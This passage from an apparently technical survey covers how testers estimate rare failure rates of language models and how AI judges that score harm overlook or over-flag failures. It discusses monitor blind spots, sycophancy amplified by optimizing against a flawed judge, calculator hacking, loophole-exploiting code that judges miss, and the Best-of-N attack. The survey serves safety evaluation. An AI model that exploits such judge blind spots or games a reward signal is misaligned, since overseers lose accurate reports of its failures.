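| Weighted ensemble (Liu and colleagues) | Internals for the best version; otherwise, the ability to continue and score partial replies | About 2 times fewer replies | About 1 in 100,000 and above |
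| Learned input sampler (Kim and colleagues) | Answers only, plus a known input distribution | 1 to 156 times fewer runs, median about 4.6 | About 1 in 10,000 and above |

The factors aren't directly comparable, because they count different things and usually grow as failures become rarer. A factor of 800 for failures that occur once in 10 million samples doesn't show that the trained sampler would beat a steered model on failures that occur once in 10,000. For outside testers of a commercial model, most of these methods are either unavailable or untested in the form they could use. The weighted ensemble can run without access to the model's internals, but that version did worse than plain sampling in the rare-story test.

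The best method also depends on how testers score mistakes. Wu and Hilton used a loss function that assigns 6.7 to an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 to one ten times too high. An estimate of zero has an infinite loss, so they first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the known true rates, which a developer who needed an estimate wouldn't have.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) replaces this with a loss that stays finite at zero and has an adjustable penalty for underestimates. The paper compares the earlier methods with a new one that moves a model's activations toward the target output in stages. When the loss treated high and low estimates about equally, the new method was best for two of the three model sizes and nearly tied for best on the other. When the loss penalized underestimates much more heavily,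 the older method of recombining activations was best because its estimates were usually too high.

Developers should therefore choose the penalty before they compare methods. A method that usually overestimates may suit a safety decision, but its estimate isn't an upper confidence bound, because it could still be too low for the next failure. Parulekar and Liu also found that the importance samplers often returned zero for the rarest targets because their searches failed.

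### How rare a rate researchers can check

To check an estimate, researchers need the true rate, which they usually measure by plain sampling. Measuring a rate p with a standard error of 20% of p takes about 25/p runs, enough to expect 25 failures. At one cent per run, that is $250,000 for a one-in-a-million failure and $250 million for a one-in-a-billion failure. Researchers can therefore confirm that a method works only on failures common enough that they can afford to measure the rate by plain sampling, without the method.

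The studies that estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion used small models and simple events. Wu and Hilton would expect only about four occurrences of their rarest targets in 4.3 billion inputs. Yang and colleagues chose events whose probabilities they could estimate reliably in other ways, and they criticize earlier studies for relying on sparse counts or on a model's judgment of what counts as a failure. But the presence of a particular token is very different from a harmful reply, so a method's success on such simple events doesn't establish that it would work as well on harm.

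Sparse counts can also distort a comparison. Angell and colleagues used 10,000 plain replies per request as their reference and excluded requests with no harmful replies. If a request's true failure rate is one in 100,000, they would have a 90% chance of excluding it. In the other 10% of cases, the reference rate would be at least one in 10,000, which is at least ten times too high, so a correct estimate would look far too low.

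The same paper lists an estimate of 5 × 10⁻¹² for one request to Phi-4. The calculation can produce a number this small from a modest sample because it multiplies small weights. But seeing one such failure by plain sampling would take about 200 billion replies on average, so nobody has checked whether the method is accurate at that level. Testers who use these methods beyond the range in the table are assuming that the altered model still covers the important failures, or that the line stays straight.

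### One named failure on one prompt

A precise failure rate for one prompt can also be a poor guide to how often a model will fail in use. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each harmful request 25 times, without trying to trick the model being tested. Phi-4's estimated failure rate on one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes was about one in a million, but on the worst rewording it was 19%.

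If a team samples 500 replies per prompt, a budget of 10,000 replies covers only 20 prompts. A team that wants the overall rate p could instead draw a new prompt from the use distribution for each reply from the less safe model. The weighted average is still an unbiased estimate of p, and the same budget covers 10,000 prompts. The formulas from Reichherzer and colleagues allow prompts to vary, but their experiments used fixed ones.

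Before testing starts, all these methods need a rule for recognizing the failure. Several then make that failure more common in a particular way. A model with its refusal direction removed will comply with more harmful requests, but it may be no more likely to reveal one user's data to another, because that failure may not involve refusing. Likewise, reversing a round of safety training amplifies only the failures that the training affected.

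A team could notice an unexpected kind of failure while reading replies from an altered, less safe model, and then estimate its rate. But if the team doesn't recognize the failure, or that model rarely produces it, an accurate estimate for the failure the team named gives no information about the unexpected one.

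## When a learned model judges severity

Reichherzer and colleagues counted insecure comparisons in code, each of which a parser could identify. Most harms are harder to define, so testers usually have a language model score the outcomes. This judge can mistakenly overlook a severe outcome (an oversight) or flag a harmless one (a false alarm).

### Oversights in the miss formula

Let b be the share of severe outcomes that the judge overlooks, and suppose that oversights are independent of one another. A test then reveals a failure only if the system fails and the judge notices, which has probability p(1 − b). The chance that n tests reveal nothing is

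(1 − p(1 − b))ⁿ ≈ exp(−np(1 − b)).

To keep this chance at the level a perfect judge would give, the team has to multiply its budget by 1/(1 − b). For a failure rate of one in 1,000:

| Share overlooked (b) | Chance that 3,000 tests reveal nothing | Tests needed to reduce that chance to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 2,995 |
| 10% | 6.7% | 3,328 |
| 50% | 22% | 5,990 |
| 90% | 74% | 29,956 |
| 100% | 100% | No number is enough |

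The upper bound after a clean run grows by the same factor, from 3/n to 3/((1 − b)n).

An average value of b can hide a failure mode that the judge never flags. Suppose a system has two failure modes, A and B, and each occurs once in 2,000 uses. One judge misses half the cases of each mode, while another catches every case of A and no case of B. Both judges have a b of 50% and leave a 22% chance that 3,000 tests reveal no failures. With 30,000 tests, the first judge will almost certainly catch both modes, but the second will still miss B. Scoring each outcome twice could reduce the first judge's b to 25% if its errors are random, but wouldn't help the second judge.

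*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes a case like the second judge, in an AI agent that takes orders for a coffee brand. Human reviewers found 23 distinct defects in 100 conversations, and the automated pass/fail check flagged none of them. The judge had often recorded such problems, writing 114 notes about faults in the cart or the order confirmation in a set of 220 conversations. But its scoring form had no category for these faults, so it filed 113 of the notes under "brand voice", and the pass/fail check didn't use the judge's scores. The oversight rate for the 23 defects was 100% because of how the developers had connected the parts.

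A judge's own safeguards can have a similar effect. *UDHRBench* (2026), a human rights benchmark, reports that one judge's safety filter disproportionately refused to score the misaligned cases. If testers count a missing score as a pass, they will miss those cases.

### False alarms and human review

Suppose a failure occurs once in 100,000 uses, and the judge flags every such failure but also 0.1% of harmless outcomes. In 300,000 tests, it will flag about 3 real failures and 300 harmless outcomes.

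The judge could still look excellent on a benchmark where half the cases were harmful, because 99.9% of its flags would be correct, compared with 1% here. *SITO* (2026), a study of a commercial text-safety service, therefore also calculates the share of correct flags for settings where only 1%, 5% or 10% of messages are harmful. Rare failures occur at far lower rates than even these.

Human reviewers can filter out false alarms fairly quickly. At five minutes per flag, they could check all 303 flags in about 25 hours, whereas reading all 300,000 outcomes would take 25,000 hours. But the work per real failure grows as failures become rarer. At one failure in a million uses, reviewers would have to check about a thousand false alarms for each real failure.

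Reviewing flags doesn't catch the judge's oversights, because the reviewers never see the outcomes that the judge passed. If b is 50%, they will see only one or two of the three real failures. Any that they wrongly dismiss reduce the number found further.

Anthropic uses this division of labor in Petri, its tool for auditing language models. AI judges score every conversation, and people review the most concerning ones. *Petri 2.0* (2026) uses three models from different companies to score each conversation. Together they should miss fewer problems than one model would, unless they all overlook the same ones.

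To find oversights, people have to read outcomes that the judge didn't flag. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), a study of judges that check answers against source documents, includes unflagged outcomes in its human review. When failures are rare, finding oversights takes about as much reading as plain sampling without a judge, for the same reason that checking a severity model's recall does.

A low flag rate limits the false-alarm rate, since every false alarm is a flag. In OpenAI's simulated deployments, Williams and colleagues forecast that GPT-5.4 would show a behavior called calculator hacking in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies. The judge's false-alarm rate on the simulated replies can't have been much higher than that, but it could have missed any share of the actual cases. The researchers ran the same judge on real traffic after release to check their forecasts. If the judge misses a behavior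 in both simulated and real traffic, the forecast will appear correct.

### Accurate on average, wrong on every bad reply

A judge can have a tiny average error and still be wrong about every severe outcome. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, show this with a simple model. A system usually gives a good reply, and it gives one of several bad replies with total probability ε. The true score is 0 for the good reply and −1 for every bad one. The judge also scores the good reply 0, but it gives every bad reply a positive score, γ. Its average error is

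ε × (1 + γ).

If ε is one in 1,000 and γ is 1, the average error is only 0.002, although the judge scores every bad reply two points too high. A check of 100 random replies has a 90% chance of containing no bad ones, in which case the judge will seem perfect.

Selecting replies by their score exposes the error. If someone draws 1,000 replies and keeps the one with the highest score, there is a 63% chance that the draw includes a bad reply, which will then win. Training a system to earn higher scores has a similar effect. In the researchers' model, the share of bad replies after training is

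ε × exp(βγ) / (1 − ε + ε × exp(βγ)),

where β is the strength of the training. With β at 10, bad replies rise from 0.1% of the total to 96%.

The researchers also tried this with a language model that answered trivia questions after the user had endorsed a wrong answer. The model agreed with the wrong answer 3.1% of the time, and the judge rewarded agreement. They calculated that optimizing for the judge's score would raise the error rate to 37.7%. Correcting the judge with 256 labels on the model's ordinary answers left the error rate above 33%. They then used envelope sampling, which selects answers to label from those a model might give after optimization. With 256 of these labels, the error rate fell to 2.1%.

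Safety testers could borrow the idea by reading some of the replies with the best scores as well as the worst. This would reveal bad replies that the judge scores among the best, but not those that it scores the same as ordinary replies, because their scores wouldn't stand out.

Selecting for the highest harm scores instead turns up false alarms. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labeled 6,642 replies to attack prompts, all flagged as harmful by an automated judge, and rated only 1,437 (22%) as harmful. (The paper swaps this percentage with the one for the remaining replies.) One of the attacks, Best-of-N, tries up to 10,000 variations of a request and keeps the reply that a judge rates most likely to be harmful. It appeared to be the strongest attack in one comparison but was the weakest once the researchers corrected for false alarms.

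Four other judges, tested on a balanced subset of these replies, did only slightly better than chance. They also tended to make the same mistakes. Three of them were right 51% to 59% of the time overall, but only 17% to 30% of the time on replies that all the other judges had got wrong. A vote among these judges would therefore have repeated many of their errors. Because every reply in the study had already triggered one judge, the results don't show how judges perform on ordinary replies or how many harmful replies that first judge missed.

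### Measured oversight rates

Two studies had people label both flagged and unflagged replies, so their results do allow an estimate of b. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) reports a false-negative rate of 9.6% for its judge, but this is 26 missed harmful replies divided by all 270 replies in the sample. The paper's other figures imply that people marked about 195 replies as harmful, so the judge missed about 13% of them. Most of the harms it missed were subtle.

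*SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that take audio input, also uses all replies as the denominator and reports 3 oversights in 500. People had marked 186 of the 500 as unsafe, so b was 3/186, or 1.6%, with a 95% upper bound of about 4%. This judge was much more prone to false alarms, flagging 43 of the 314 safe replies (14%).

*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 language models on 1,505 examples of misbehavior, each paired with a harmless example. The share of misbehavior that each model missed ranged from under 10% to about 70%, and models that missed less tended to raise more false alarms.

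Detection also depends on the kind of misbehavior. Models were best at detecting open safety violations and often overlooked answers that deferred to the user's opinion. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) similarly finds that judges recognize explicit harms such as violence better than harmful advice in regulated fields such as finance. Testers therefore can't assume that a miss rate measured on one kind of harm applies to another.

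Training a judge on known failures can make this worse. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a small model to recognize insecure code, and the share of such code it missed fell from 59% to zero, but the share it missed of code that exploited loopholes in its task rose to 86%. A team that tested the new judge only on insecure code would have seen only the improvement.

Human labels contain errors too. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) attributes a disagreement between a person and a judge to the person's misreading of the scoring rule. OpenAI reports that AI judges found some misaligned behavior that users apparently hadn't noticed. If people and the judge overlook the same failures, comparing their labels will make b look too low.

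### Correcting the count with trusted labels

If testers know the judge's error rates, they can correct its count of failures. Let f be the false-alarm rate. The share of outcomes that the judge flags is p(1 − b) + (1 − p)f on average, and solving for p gives

p = (flag rate − f) / (1 − b − f).

This is the Rogan-Gladen correction, published in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models and adds a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in both error rates. If a judge flags 3% of replies, with a false-alarm rate of 1% and a miss rate of 20%, the corrected failure rate is 2.5%.

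The correction works poorly when failures are much rarer than false alarms. With p at 0.001%, f at 0.1% and no oversights, the judge flags 0.101% of outcomes. If the testers believe f is 0.099%, they will estimate p at twice its true value. Measuring f to within 1% of its value would take about 10 million labeled harmless outcomes.

Prediction-powered inference doesn't need separate estimates of b and f. Testers take the judge's flag rate on all outcomes and subtract its average error on a random sample of m outcomes that people have labeled:

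estimate of p = flag rate − (false alarms − oversights) / m.

The estimate is unbiased, but the variance formula in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows that it is imprecise for rare failures. When p is small, the labeled sample contributes a standard error of about √((f + pb)/m). With 1,000 labels and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, that standard error is 0.1%, a hundred times the failure rate in the example. The software from *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) requires at least 15 labels to use the method. That may be enough for common outcomes, but a random sample of 15 would almost never include a rare failure.

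A team looking for rare failures should usually review every flag. If the reviewers make no mistakes, false alarms don't affect the estimate of p, which is the number of confirmed failures divided by n(1 − b). With no confirmed failures, the estimate is zero whatever b is. Zhang and colleagues point out that the Rogan-Gladen correction also can't recover the true rate if the judge flags nothing. The upper bound of 3/((1 − b)n) still works, but only if the team has evidence that b is well below 100%.

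### How many severe examples a judge must catch

A team can get that evidence by giving the judge k outcomes that people have already confirmed as severe. If the judge catches them all, the clean-run formula puts the 95% upper bound on b at 1 − 0.05^(1/k), or about 3/k when k is large:

| Severe examples, all caught | Upper bound on b | Most that the budget must grow |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 1.8 times |
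| 29 | 9.8% | 1.11 times |
| 59 | 5.0% | 1.05 times |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.01 times |

The first few examples of a failure mode are the most useful. Five are enough to show that the budget for that mode needs to grow by a factor of less than two, and another 294 would save less than half of the larger budget. A team with 60 labeled examples would learn more from five of each of 12 modes than from 60 of one, because the greatest danger is a mode that the judge never recognizes.

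The bound on p also has to allow for uncertainty about b. Suppose 10,000 tests produce no confirmed failures and the judge has caught 29 out of 29 severe examples. Allowing a 2.5% chance of error in each bound, the team can say with 95% confidence that p is at most 0.042%, compared with 0.030% for a perfect judge.

Examples for measuring the judge's oversight rate are hard to find. Random sampling takes too many tests, as it does for measuring a severity model's recall. Using the judge to search doesn't work either, because it would find only the examples it catches, so its measured oversight rate would be zero whatever the true rate.

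Testers can instead write severe examples themselves or take them from incident reports, less safe versions of the system, or the positive controls that Kaur recommends for measuring hit rates. The Rogan-Gladen correction still works when severe cases are far more common among the labeled examples than in the tests, as long as the judge's error rates are the same in both. But a deliberately unsafe model may produce failures that are easier to recognize than those of a finished product. In AutoMonitor-Bench, two experts had to agree before an example counted as exploiting a loophole, which probably excluded some of the hardest cases. An oversight rate measured on these easier examples may be too low.

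### The scoring rule is part of the event

A stricter judge, meaning one that counts more kinds of replies as failures, can raise the true failure rate, p. If a team counts only complete, working instructions for a nerve agent, the failure rate might be one in a million, and the team would need about 3 million tests for a 95% chance of seeing a failure. If it counts any reply with useful technical detail, the rate might be one in 1,000, and 3,000 tests would be enough. The additional flagged replies are failures under the new rule, not false alarms.

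Kaur argues that a more sensitive scoring rule can make it feasible to test for a category of harm. But the conclusion then applies to the broader event that the rule detects.

A clean run under the stricter rule doesn't by itself lower the upper bound on the rate of the worst replies. If none of 3,000 test replies contains useful technical detail, the upper bound on the rate of such replies is 0.1%, and the same bound applies to complete instructions. To claim a lower rate of complete instructions, the team needs to know how often a reply with some useful detail is complete. If at most one in 1,000 such replies is complete, the bound on complete instructions falls to one in a million. The team could estimate this ratio on a less safe model, where both kinds of reply are more common, but it would have to assume that the ratio is no higher in the model under test.

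Testers also need to use the same scoring rule when they compare results. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) scored the same replies with a language model and with a search for set phrases. The phrase search labeled less than 1% of the replies unsafe and missed most of the unsafe ones. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, people counted a reply as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions wouldn't work. A team that counted only working instructions would report a lower harm rate for the same model.
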